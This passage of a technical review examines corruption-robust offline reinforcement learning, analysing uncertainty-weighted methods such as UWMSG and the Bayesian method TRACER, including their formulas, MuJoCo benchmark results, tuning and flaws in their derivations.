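He and colleagues studied a problem in which the learner chooses a feature vector in each of $K$ rounds and receives a reward that is linear in it. An adversary sees the choice and then alters the reward, by amounts that add up to $C$ over all rounds. The standard algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each vector's estimated reward and picks the vector with the highest total. With an unweighted fit and a confidence radius widened to allow for corruption, its regret (the total shortfall from the best choices) was of order $d\sqrt K+dC\sqrt K$, where $d$ is the number of features. Weights of $\min(1,\alpha/U)$ reduced this to $d\sqrt K+dC$, which matches known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. With 10 features, a million rounds and $C=100$, the corruption term without weights is a million, which guarantees nothing if each round can add 1 to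 the regret. The weights reduce it to a thousand.

An online learner computes each weight once from earlier rounds, without iteration, whereas an offline learner has all its data at once and must find the weights together. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) bridged the two settings in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They replaced the linear uncertainty with the ratio of prediction gap to training gap, which works for general function classes, and extended the method to online problems with several steps. Their bound depends on the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times that candidate functions that agreed on all earlier data can disagree on new data. An offline learner cannot seek out such data, so dataset coverage replaces the eluder dimension in the offline bound.

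The results so far concern learners that estimate values by regression. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the weights to learners that estimate the environment's transition probabilities by maximum likelihood. In regression, the corruption term splits into uncertainty times corruption, and the weight cancels the uncertainty. A log-likelihood does not split this way, so the paper recovers a similar product by measuring uncertainty as the total variation distance between two models' predictions (half the summed absolute difference in their probabilities) and by assuming that no candidate model's probabilities differ from the true ones by more than a fixed factor.

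The offline algorithm reuses the weight iteration. It keeps a set of plausible models and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set, so it needs no separate penalty for each action. With uniform coverage, the corruption term in its bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $H$. The theory assumes known rewards and has no accompanying experiments. It also requires that the adversary never produce a next state that is impossible in the true environment. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action lead to only one possible next state, so the theory doesn't cover any corruption of the dynamics there.

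### Where pessimistic penalties break the analysis

The bounds so far grow with the number of features, and modern systems may have more features than data points. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where only a few features, $s$ out of $d$, matter and the learner does not know which. The paper uses robust regression instead of uncertainty weights, but its main negative finding concerns the kind of penalty that CR-PEVI also subtracts.

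Value iteration of this type fixes its estimates first and then picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, so the proof needs a large enough penalty at every state-action pair. When the relevant features are unknown, a safe penalty must allow for the worst set of $2s$ features at each pair, and that set varies between pairs. Tran and colleagues give an example with random binary features in which the squared uncertainty behind the penalty averages about twice what it would be for one fixed set. The excess is about $s/\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ is typically of order one over the square root of the sample size, the excess grows with the sample size and the usual bound becomes useless. They show that the proof technique fails, but do not show that the algorithm performs badly. With uniform coverage, the penalty can be zero and the problem does not arise.

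Their alternative is an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy before evaluating it. The critic then only has to underestimate that policy's value from the starting state, so it doesn't need a penalty at every state and action. If the data covers the optimal policy, corrupting a share $\epsilon$ of the episodes causes a loss of order $\sqrt{s\epsilon}$, with no polynomial dependence on $d$. That result relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. A faster method gives a worse bound, which scales with $\epsilon^{1/4}$ instead of $\epsilon^{1/2}$. At a corruption rate of 1%, this raises the $\epsilon$ factor from 0.1 to 0.32. Even with the faster method, the critic must solve a hard optimisation problem over sparse sets of features.

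## Uncertainty-weighted MSG in practice

Since CR-PEVI is impractical with neural networks, Ye and colleagues kept its weighted fit for their experiments and took almost everything else from MSG. UWMSG trains MSG's independent critics, but it divides each transition's squared error by a number that grows with the critics' disagreement about that transition. If the number is always 1, UWMSG is the same as MSG. (In this section $\beta$ is again MSG's penalty multiplier, not the confidence radius.)

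### One training step

For a transition $(s,a,r,s')$, critic $i$ has the loss

$$\frac{\big(y_i-Q_i(s,a)\big)^2}{\sigma(s,a)^2},\qquad \sigma(s,a)=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mu\,\operatorname{std}_j Q_j(s,a),\;1,\;M\big).$$

The clip function raises values below 1 to 1 and lowers values above $M$ to $M$. Ye and colleagues set $M$ to 10 and call $\mu$ the uncertainty ratio. A training step goes as follows.

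1. Draw 256 transitions from the dataset.
2. For each one, let the policy pick an action $a'$ in the recorded next state, and compute ten targets $y_i=r+\gamma\bar Q_i(s',a')$, each from that critic's own slowly updated copy.
3. Take the standard deviation of the ten critics' estimates at the recorded state and action, and convert it to $\sigma$.
4. Update every critic to reduce its weighted loss, treating $\sigma$ as a constant.
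5. Update the policy to raise the mean estimate minus $\beta$ times the disagreement, at the actions it now picks in the recorded states.
6. Move each slow copy 0.5% of the way towards its critic.

Training repeats this three million times. The code builds on SAC-N, so the targets and the policy objective also contain SAC's entropy bonus.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5. If the critics' estimates for a transition have a standard deviation of 1.5, multiplying by $\mu$ gives 0.75, which the clip raises to 1, so the transition keeps its full weight. With a standard deviation of 10, $\sigma$ is 5 and the weight is 1/25. If both targets are 20 away from a critic's estimate, the first transition adds 400 to the loss and the second adds 16. The second transition's weight is reduced just as much if its target is correct and the critic is wrong.

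Treating $\sigma$ as a constant in step 4 prevents the critics from lowering their loss by disagreeing more. Otherwise, doubling $\sigma$ from 5 to 10 would cut the second transition's loss from 16 to 4 without improving the fit. Models that learn their own noise level usually prevent this with an extra term that grows with $\sigma$, but UWMSG has no such term. If $\sigma$ were not held constant, the values might explode, as they did at weak settings in An and colleagues' failed attempt to reward critics directly for disagreeing.

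### Three versions of the weight

The formula above comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a simpler one, without $\mu$ or $M$, that differs between versions of the paper. In the conference proceedings, Ye and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the larger of 1 and the standard deviation. In a later revision, they set $\sigma^2$ to that maximum instead. The weight is $1/\sigma^2$ in every case, so the choice makes a large difference.

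| Disagreement | Revised main text, $\sigma^2=\max(1,\text{std})$ | Proceedings, $\sigma=\max(1,\text{std})$ | Appendix, $\mu=0.5$, $M=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |

When $\mu = 1$, the appendix formula matches the proceedings formula for disagreements up to 10. The experiments probably used the appendix formula, since only that formula contains $\mu$ and the paper lists a tuned value for every setting. YangRui2015 published the code as *Uncertainty Weighted MSG for Offline RL with Data Corruption*. Its instructions include the option that turns on the weights but not the formula.

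Only the revised main text follows the theory, where the weight is inversely proportional to the uncertainty. In the appendix, the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty, so when the disagreement rises from 4 to 20, the uncertainty grows fivefold and the weight falls 25-fold. This still limits the influence of a false label on a rare transition, but it discards more of the information in correct labels than the proof requires.

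The weight also depends on the units of reward. In the theory, an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments, an agent that earns 5 per step on HalfCheetah has a discounted value of about 500, and with $\mu$ at 0.5 the weights start to fall at a disagreement of 2, or 0.4% of that value. Doubling every reward would leave the task unchanged but double the disagreement, and many weights would fall to a quarter of their previous values. So a value of $\mu$ that works on one robot may not work on another.

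The weights affect training mainly through their differences between transitions. The optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every loss by 1/100 changes almost nothing. With $\mu$ at 0.5, if the critics' disagreement exceeded 20 on every transition, all the weights would be 1/100 and UWMSG would train much like MSG. The same would happen if the disagreement never rose above 2. Ye and colleagues do not report how $\sigma$ varies across the dataset, so it is unclear how far the method was from either extreme.

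### Weighting recorded actions and penalising new ones

UWMSG uses ensemble disagreement to weight recorded actions while the critics train and to penalize the policy's own actions while the policy trains. If the critics' estimates for a recorded action have a standard deviation of 10 and $\mu$ is 0.5, the transition's contribution to the critics' loss is multiplied by 1/25. If the policy then considers the same action, a $\beta$ of 4 subtracts 40 from its value. Only the policy step follows the gradient of the disagreement, which moves the policy towards actions that the critics agree on.

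The weighting and the penalty can reinforce each other. When a transition has a low weight, the critics are trained less strongly to match their targets for it, so their estimates may continue to differ, which keeps the weight low and the penalty high. The theory has a similar loop, in which lower weights raise the uncertainty until the weights settle. In UWMSG, the limit $M$ stops any weight from falling below 1/100.

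The method would probably do little for SAC-N or EDAC, whose critics hardly disagree about recorded actions, so $\sigma$ would stay near 1.

*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes UWAC, an earlier method for clean data that also weights transitions by uncertainty. UWAC detects out-of-distribution states and actions and reduces their contribution to training. It estimates uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. According to Ye and colleagues, UWAC divides the squared error by the variance of $Q(s',a')$, the value at the next state and the policy's action there, whereas UWMSG measures disagreement about $Q(s,a)$, the value at the recorded state and action.

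The difference could matter when the data record a next state that the robot never reached. Such a state should immediately raise the uncertainty of $Q(s',a')$, which would lower the transition's weight in UWAC. In UWMSG, the false next state must first spread the critics' ten targets apart, and the disagreement at the recorded action grows only as the critics fit those targets. Neither paper compares the two weights on corrupted data, though Ye and colleagues note that their method could use other uncertainty estimates in place of the ensemble.

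### What the ensemble spread replaces

The weights in the theory don't depend on the recorded rewards and next states, but ensemble disagreement does, because the critics train on them. Ye and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as measuring the "intrinsic variance of the corrupted data", which differs from the justification in their proof.

UWMSG could therefore outperform MSG because it limits the damage from false labels where data is sparse, as in the theory, or because its critics disagree more about false records, which then receive less weight. Returns alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

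The formal link between disagreement and the theory's uncertainty is also weaker than it looks. In the linear case, Ye and colleagues equate the squared uncertainty with the variance of a fitted value, which describes how the fit would vary with different label noise. Disagreement among UWMSG's critics does not measure this variance, because they all train on the same labels.

In the earlier example with 990 transitions in one direction and 10 in another, the theoretical uncertainties are about 0.03 and 0.32. But least squares has only one solution there, so ten linear critics would converge to it from any starting weights and would not disagree in either direction. Giving each critic its own random resample of the data would restore some variation. In UWMSG, the disagreement has to come from the networks' nonlinearity, gaps in the data and unfinished training. It may still be larger where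 data is thin, as An and colleagues found for random actions, but the linear result does not prove this.

Disagreement in MSG also includes uncertainty about later steps, whereas the theory's uncertainty concerns only the recorded state and action. A transition with thousands of close neighbours can therefore receive a lower weight in MSG if the policy later enters poorly covered states.

The theoretical algorithm computes the weights iteratively before it fits any values. Ye and colleagues judged this too cumbersome to combine with an ensemble and described their version as a single iteration. In practice, UWMSG recomputes $\sigma$ at every step from critics that are still learning. New networks usually give estimates close to zero, so the critics probably disagree little early in training, and corrupted records would then have nearly full influence.

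### Returns on corrupted data

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on the twelve combinations of robot and attack in which SAC-N and EDAC mostly failed. Each result is the average return over ten seeds ± the standard deviation. The last column shows the gain over MSG divided by its standard error. Where this ratio is below about 2, chance could plausibly explain the gain.

| Robot | Attack | UWMSG | MSG | Gain | Gain / standard error |
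|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random reward | 7,300 ± 169 | 4,340 ± 3,959 | 2,960 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Random next state | 1,425 ± 1,660 | 213 ± 793 | 1,212 | 2.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial reward | 1,017 ± 504 | 243 ± 339 | 774 | 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial next state | 4,144 ± 1,438 | −87 ± 1,056 | 4,232 | 7.5 |
| Walker2d | Random reward | 2,190 ± 603 | 539 ± 535 | 1,651 | 6.5 |
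| Walker2d | Random next state | 2,279 ± 706 | 2,123 ± 822 | 156 | 0.5 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial reward | 1,433 ± 592 | 606 ± 311 | 828 | 3.9 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial next state | 946 ± 300 | 506 ± 176 | 440 | 4.0 |
| Hopper | Random reward | 2,021 ± 889 | 1,600 ± 815 | 422 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | Random next state | 2,116 ± 619 | 1,553 ± 533 | 564 | 2.2 |
| Hopper | Adversarial reward | 751 ± 73 | 651 ± 58 | 100 | 3.4 |
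| Hopper | Adversarial next state | 931 ± 228 | 718 ± 204 | 214 | 2.2 |

UWMSG had a higher average return than MSG in all twelve settings, which would be very unlikely if the weights had no effect. The clearest gains were on HalfCheetah with adversarial next states, where MSG failed completely, and on Walker2d with random rewards, where UWMSG's return was four times as high as MSG's. In six settings, the gain was smaller than the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. Two of those gains, on Walker2d with random next states and on Hopper with random rewards, are too small to distinguish from noise.

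On HalfCheetah with random rewards, MSG's standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean, as would be expected if about six of the ten agents reached a return of about 7,300 and the others failed. UWMSG seems to have made training more reliable here without raising the best return. SAC-N and EDAC did about as well as UWMSG without uncertainty weights.

Averaged over all settings, the returns were 2,212.8 for UWMSG, 1,083.6 for MSG, 630.0 for EDAC and 607.1 for SAC-N. The reported 104% improvement over MSG comes from these averages. But HalfCheetah's returns can be much larger than the other robots', and two of its settings account for 53% of the total gain. On D4RL's normalised scale, UWMSG averages 37.6 and MSG 22.5, a 67% improvement. UWMSG raises the normalised average from 11.7 to 30.2 on HalfCheetah, from 20.5 to 37.3 on Walker2d and from 35.4 to 45.3 on Hopper.

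The study compared UWMSG only with other ensemble methods. Behaviour cloning would have been a useful baseline because it uses neither rewards nor next states, so these attacks cannot affect it. On HalfCheetah, imitating the medium data earns about 5 per step, or a return of about 5,000, which is more than UWMSG achieved in three of the four settings. On Walker2d, An and colleagues' clean score for behaviour cloning is 20.3, while UWMSG scored 20.6 with adversarial next states and between 31 and 50 otherwise. On Hopper, UWMSG scored above behaviour cloning's 16.6 under every attack. The weights therefore recovered much of what MSG had lost, but on HalfCheetah it would usually have been better to ignore the corrupted elements.

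Ye and colleagues also varied the corruption rate at a fixed scale, with five seeds, and UWMSG's returns fell gradually as the rate rose. In the main experiments, its learning curves were stable, without the late collapses that sometimes occurred with SAC-N and EDAC.

### Tuning and missing ablations

Ye and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each robot and attack. They chose $\beta$ from 4 and 6 and used the same value for MSG and UWMSG. For UWMSG they also chose $\mu$ from 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, so they could try up to five settings of UWMSG for each setting of MSG.

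| Attack | $\mu$, HalfCheetah | $\mu$, Walker2d | $\mu$, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Random next state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial reward | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial next state | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Trying five values of $\mu$ and keeping the best can produce a gain by luck. If all five worked equally well, the best ten-seed average would be expected to exceed the true average by about 1.16 standard errors. That is about 260 on Walker2d with random next states, where the reported gain is 156, and about 330 on Hopper with random rewards, where the gain is 422. On HalfCheetah with adversarial next states, it is about 530, far below the gain of 4,232. Fresh seeds for the final runs would remove this bias, but the paper does not say whether the final runs used them.

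Choosing $\mu$ is a larger problem in practice, because someone with a corrupted dataset and no simulator could not compare returns. In theory, $\mu$ should increase with the cumulative corruption $\zeta$, because the threshold $\alpha$ should shrink as $\zeta$ grows and a smaller $\alpha$ corresponds to a larger $\mu$. The tuned values do not follow this rule consistently. Ye and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ as the number of corrupted transitions times the corruption scale. By that estimate, $\zeta$ varies more than 600-fold across the settings, while $\mu$ varies only fivefold. On HalfCheetah, $\mu$ rises with $\zeta$, but on Walker2d the setting with the most corruption has the smallest $\mu$.

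Part of the problem is the estimate, which makes the random reward attack on HalfCheetah ten times as large as the adversarial one because their scales are 30 and 3. But if the true reward is 5, replacing it with a random value between −30 and 30 changes it by about 15 on average, while multiplying it by −3 changes it by 20. The adversarial attack is then larger, which agrees better with UWMSG's returns of 7,300 under the random attack and 1,017 under the adversarial one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not hold for rewards, but they also use it to conclude that false next states do more harm than false rewards for the same amount of corruption. That comparison is unreliable because one scale is in units of reward and the other is in standard deviations of the robot's state.

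According to YangRui2015, the same program runs MSG when the weighting option is off, so differences in code cannot explain the gain over MSG. But the appendices contain no ablation of $\mu$, the limit $M$ or the number of critics. There is also no test that randomly shuffles the same weights among transitions. If shuffled weights worked as well, the benefit would come from making the updates uneven, not from the critics' disagreement. A second control could weight transitions by how many close neighbours they have in the dataset. This would isolate the effect of coverage, the only part of the weighting that the theory supports.

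## TRACER: Bayesian inference of action values from corrupted data

TRACER builds on Robust IQL (RIQL), whose policy copies recorded actions, whereas UWMSG keeps MSG's policy step, which maximises a value estimate. TRACER adds critics that estimate a whole distribution of returns, and networks that predict parts of each transition from the other parts. According to Yang, Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), it was the first method to apply Bayesian inference to offline learning from corrupted data.

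(In this section $K$ is the number of critics, $\alpha$ is a quantile, and $\beta$ again sets the strength of IQL's weighted imitation.)

### What TRACER takes from Robust IQL

RIQL changes IQL in three ways. It rescales states and next states to a common mean and variance, fits the critics with the Huber loss, and replaces the minimum of two critics with an adjustable quantile. The Huber loss with threshold $\kappa$ is

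$$l_\kappa(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |x|\le\kappa\\ |x|-\kappa/2 & \text{if } |x|>\kappa\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss has a constant slope beyond its threshold, so a target 20 away from the critic's estimate produces the same size of gradient as a target 1 away. In state C of the three-state chain, 3 records in 10 show a reward of −10 instead of 10. The squared loss gives an estimate of 4, the mean, while the Huber loss with $\kappa=0.1$ gives 9.96, close to the median. The same property is a drawback when outcomes really are random. If an action gives a reward of 10 three times in ten and nothing otherwise, the Huber loss gives an estimate of 0.04 instead of the correct 3.

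Yang, Zhong and colleagues removed RIQL's three changes one at a time on Walker2d and Hopper, with a fifth of each element corrupted. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

To find the $\alpha$-quantile, RIQL sorts the $K$ estimates and takes the one at position $\alpha(K-1)+1$, interpolating if the position falls between two estimates. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the position is a whole number, then

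$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\alpha]\approx m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)(K-1)+0.625}{K+0.25}\right)\sigma.$$

At $\alpha=0$, this formula is almost the same as the one An and colleagues used for the minimum. With five critics, it gives the penalties below, where the second row is interpolated between the first and third.

| $\alpha$ | Estimate used | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest | $1.18\sigma$ |
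| 0.1 | Between lowest and second lowest | $0.91\sigma$ |
| 0.25 | Second lowest | $0.50\sigma$ |
| 0.5 | Median | 0 |

Lowering $\alpha$ increases the penalty, as does adding critics when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Under random corruption, TRACER always uses five critics and nearly always sets $\alpha$ to 0.25. These settings are slightly less pessimistic than IQL's usual minimum over two critics.

The quantile enters both the state value and the imitation weight $\exp(\beta(Q_\alpha-V))$, so the policy copies a record less when the critics disagree about it, even without Bayesian inference. For example, suppose the critics' estimates for a recorded action have a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 3. The quantile penalty lowers the action's advantage by 0.5, which multiplies its imitation weight by $e^{-1.5}\approx0.22$ if the state value stays the same.

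### Posteriors and the evidence lower bound

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or 0, with equal prior probability, and a faulty sensor reports the right value 80% of the time. After one report of 10, the posterior probability that the action is worth 10 is 0.8.

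The calculation requires a sum over every hypothesis, which is easy for two hypotheses but infeasible for all the functions that a neural network can represent. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search through a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, for the member $q$ closest to the posterior $p$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value.

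The posterior is unknown, so the search cannot measure this distance directly. An identity gets round the problem. For data $X$ and an unknown quantity $Z$,

$$\ln p(X)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(X|Z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z|X)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound must bring $q$ closer to the posterior. The bound is higher when $q$ explains the data and stays near the prior. In the sensor example, $\ln p(X)$ is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$. The bound is −0.92 when $q$ assigns even odds and rises to −0.69, equal to $\ln p(X)$, when $q$ is the correct posterior.

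### Critics that output a distribution of returns

TRACER's critics, written $D(s,a,r)$, take the recorded reward as a third input and return quantiles instead of a single value. For a fraction $\tau$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, the output $D^\tau$ is an estimate of the return that the agent will fall short of with probability $\tau$. Each critic produces 32 of these values per transition, and their average serves as its Q-value. (The paper writes a sum, presumably leaving out the division by 32.)

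An asymmetric version of the Huber loss trains the quantiles. At $\tau=0.9$, a target above the output costs nine times as much as a target equally far below it, so the output rises until only about a tenth of the targets lie above it. The targets have the form

$$r+\gamma Z^{\tau'}(s'),$$

where $Z$ is a separate network for the distribution of returns from a state. It does the job of the state value in IQL. At each $\tau$, it trains towards the $\alpha$-quantile of the five critics with IQL's asymmetric squared loss.

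The critics receive information about the next state only through $Z(s')$. Yang, Wang and colleagues considered treating the next state as a separate observation, but a critic would then have needed $(s,a,r,s',a',r',s'')$ as input.

A quantile critic can represent conflicting targets separately. Suppose that seven records have a target of 10, and three with the same state, action and reward have a false target of −10. The critic outputs roughly −10 for $\tau$ below 0.3 and 10 above it, so the spread of the quantiles shows the conflict. However, their average is 4, the same value that the squared loss would give. Averaging the quantiles therefore loses some of the resistance to a minority of false targets that RIQL gets from the Huber loss. The effect seems small in practice, because TRACER's scores with false next states are close to RIQL's.

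### Predicting each element from the rest

TRACER adds three small observation networks. Each predicts one element of the transition from the others and from the critic's output.

| Predicted element | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Action | Return, state, reward, next state |
| Reward | Return, state, action |
| State | Return, action, reward |

Every prediction is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The first loss term fits these Gaussians to the records. For the reward network it is

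$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{(\mu-r)^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2\right],$$

and the other two networks have the same loss in more dimensions. Suppose that the network predicts a reward of 3 and the record shows −20. With $\sigma=1$ the loss is 264.5. Raising $\sigma$ to 23 cuts it to 3.6, and raising it further increases the loss again, because $\ln\sigma^2$ keeps growing. UWMSG's loss has no such term.

The second term draws a substitute action $\hat a$, reward $\hat r$ and state $\hat s$ from the three Gaussians, puts them into the transition one at a time, and penalises changes in the critic's output:

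$$\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(s,\hat a,r)\big)+\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(s,a,\hat r)\big)+\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(\hat s,a,r)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the critic's weights and $\ell$ is the Huber loss, summed over the 32 quantiles. Training on this term makes the critic predict about the same returns for a transition when a plausible substitute replaces one of its elements.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also replace the squares in the first term with the Huber loss. They define the inference loss as the sum of the two terms, balanced by a coefficient that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, but they do not specify which term it multiplies.

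### The entropy weight

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, so the exponential of its entropy is $w$. TRACER estimates the entropy $H$ of each critic's return distribution, divides it by the mean of the critic's sampled returns in the batch, and multiplies the inference loss by $1/\exp(H)$.

For example, two transitions with normalised entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 have weights of $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ and $e^{-1.5}\approx0.22$. If both have an inference loss of 10, the first contributes 6.1 to the total and the second 2.2.

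By the paper's description, the weight applies only to the inference loss, not to the loss that fits the critics to their bootstrapped targets, the loss for $Z$, or the policy's imitation loss. A record with a false reward and high entropy therefore still trains the critics at full weight through its target, and only the Huber loss limits its effect. UWMSG instead weights the bootstrapped loss. TRACER's weight reduces the influence of bad data only in an auxiliary loss, although *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* groups TRACER with UWMSG as methods that try to identify and remove such data.

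The critics also do not take the next state as an input, so two records that differ only in the next state get the same entropy, even if one is corrupted. Natural randomness widens the distribution too, so in a noisier environment some accurate records would get less weight. Whether corrupted records have higher entropy in practice has to be tested experimentally.

The printed entropy formula has a further problem. The method sorts the 32 sampled returns and measures the gaps between neighbouring returns, $\Delta D_n$, and between the corresponding fractions, $\Delta\tau_n$ (averaged over adjacent gaps). It then computes

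$$H=-\sum_n\Delta\tau_n\,\Delta D_n\,\ln\Delta\tau_n.$$

The gap $\Delta\tau_n$ is the probability that the return falls between two values that are $\Delta D_n$ apart. The probability density over that interval is $\Delta\tau_n/\Delta D_n$, but the formula uses $\Delta\tau_n$ as the density. The correct sum would be $-\sum_n\Delta\tau_n\ln(\Delta\tau_n/\Delta D_n)$.

With evenly spaced fractions, every $\Delta\tau_n$ is about 1/32, and the printed formula reduces to

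$$H\approx\frac{\ln 32}{32}\,(D_{\max}-D_{\min})\approx0.11\,(D_{\max}-D_{\min}).$$

This still measures spread, so it can rank transitions sensibly, but it gives much flatter weights than true entropy would. With true entropy and no normalisation, doubling the width of a distribution halves its weight. With the printed formula and a batch mean of 200, doubling the range from 100 to 200 only lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.90. Normalised entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would need ranges of about 5 and 14 times the mean. Dividing by the mean also reverses the ranking if the critics' average return is negative, giving wider distributions larger weights.

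### In what sense TRACER infers clean values

TRACER's training does not distinguish true records from false ones. The observation networks learn to predict the recorded actions, rewards and states, and in the standard test 30% of each are false. A reward network that relied only on the state and action would predict a typical recorded reward for them. Where most records are accurate, this prediction would be close to the true reward, and $\hat r$ would be a cleaned version of a false recorded reward. TRACER can infer clean values only in the sense that they agree with similar records. If most of those records contained the same error, the networks would reproduce it.

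The reward network can also learn to reproduce a false reward, because one of its inputs is the critic's output, which already reflects the recorded reward. Suppose the true reward is 3, the discounted future is worth 97, and the recorded reward is −20. The critic's output is then about 77 instead of 100. By subtracting a typical future value of 97 for that state and action, the network can recover the false −20. If it does, the substitute $\hat r$ equals the false reward, and the second loss term changes nothing.

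The loss has another problem if the network avoids the shortcut and predicts 3. The paper's notation suggests that $D(s,a,r)$, the output for the recorded transition, is the fixed target in the second term. If so, the loss moves the output for the substituted transition, $D_\theta(s,a,3)$, from 100 towards 77, and the critic learns to give the clean-looking transition the value of the false one. The entropy weight helps here because a low weight limits how much a suspect record changes the values of plausible versions of it.

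The state network has a harder task. In Hopper it must predict eleven numbers from the return, the reward and three torques, and many body positions fit the same inputs. Its substitute states are probably rough, so the loss may mainly smooth the critic by making it give similar values to fairly different states. Smoothing could help with noisy data even if the networks recovered none of the clean data.

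A direct test would compare $\hat a$, $\hat r$ and $\hat s$ with the clean originals, which the experimenters have. The paper does not make this comparison.

### The derivation and the direction of the KL divergence

The main text treats the records as observations and the action value as the quantity to infer, but the algebra in the appendix reverses these roles. It bounds $\ln p(D)$, the log-probability of the action value, with the action as the unknown, then does the same for the reward and the state. The observation network takes the place of the approximate posterior $q$. The formal posterior therefore describes a record's elements given its value, while the critic's distribution of values comes mainly from ordinary bootstrapped training.

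For actions, the derived loss contains the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\varphi(a|D,s,r,s')\,\|\,\pi_{\mathcal B}(a|s)\big),$$

where $p_\varphi$ is the observation network and $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ is the distribution of recorded actions. Computing it would require a formula for $\pi_{\mathcal B}$, and the learner has only samples. Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore swap the two distributions, which leaves a loss that samples can estimate, the first term above. They justify the swap by generalised variational inference, a framework that allows other measures of distance. But the result is no longer the evidence lower bound, so lowering this loss does not guarantee a better approximation to the posterior.

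The direction of the divergence matters when some of the data is false. Suppose that 70% of the recorded rewards for a situation lie close to 3 and 30% lie close to −20, and that the network must fit one Gaussian to them. The swapped divergence heavily penalises giving low probability to any recorded reward, so the best fit covers both clusters. It has a mean of −3.9, where there are hardly any records, and a standard deviation of about 10.5. The original divergence penalises giving probability to rewards that do not occur, so the best fit is centred on the cluster around 3 and gives almost no probability to the other.

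In this example, the swap removes the property that would have filtered out the false minority. The Huber loss may restore part of that property by pulling the mean back towards 3. However, the paper does not write out the revised first term, so it is unclear how the predicted standard deviation would respond.

### The robustness theorem

Yang, Wang and colleagues adapt the bound that Yang, Zhong and colleagues had proved for IQL. The new theorem limits the Wasserstein distance between value distributions under two policies, one learned from clean data and one from corrupted data. This distance is the average amount by which probability must move along the scale of values to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is

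$$\frac{2M r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{1-e^{-M\zeta/N}}+\sqrt{1-e^{-\epsilon_1}}+\sqrt{1-e^{-\epsilon_2}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions, $\zeta$ is the cumulative corruption, $M$ measures coverage, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the imitation errors on clean and corrupted data.

The corruption term in IQL's bound is proportional to $\sqrt{M\zeta/N}$, which grows without limit, while the square root that replaces it in TRACER's bound never exceeds 1. The two square roots are nearly equal at $M\zeta/N=0.1$ (0.32 and 0.31) but differ more at $M\zeta/N=2$ (1.41 and 0.93). The improvement has no practical effect because, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, both bounds are already useless once $M\zeta/N$ exceeds about 0.0001.

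The formula contains no entropy weight, variational posterior or observation network. Its proof, like the one for IQL, covers only weighted imitation, so the theorem would apply equally to RIQL. The theorem offers some support for the imitation step that the two methods share, but no reason to expect TRACER to perform better than RIQL.

The proof also replaces each state's distribution of returns with its expected return. The theorem's "value distribution" describes how expected values vary across the states that a policy visits, whereas the entropy weight depends on the spread of returns for a single transition.

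One step in the proof looks wrong as written because it compares the two policies' values state by state, although the policies may visit the states with different frequencies. Two policies can have the same value in every state, yet their distributions of values can differ if one collects its reward early and spends more time in states with little left to gain. Accounting separately for the difference in visits would probably give a similar bound.

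### Removing the Bayesian part and the weight

To test the effect of Bayesian inference, Yang, Wang and colleagues compared TRACER with DRIQL, a version of RIQL with distributional critics and no Bayesian inference. They trained both on Walker2d's medium-replay data with random simultaneous corruption, using four seeds and the same quantile and Huber threshold. TRACER did better, but the comparison covers only one robot and one attack, and they plot the results without giving scores in the text. Both methods used $\kappa=1$, while TRACER's main result on this data used $\kappa=0.1$.

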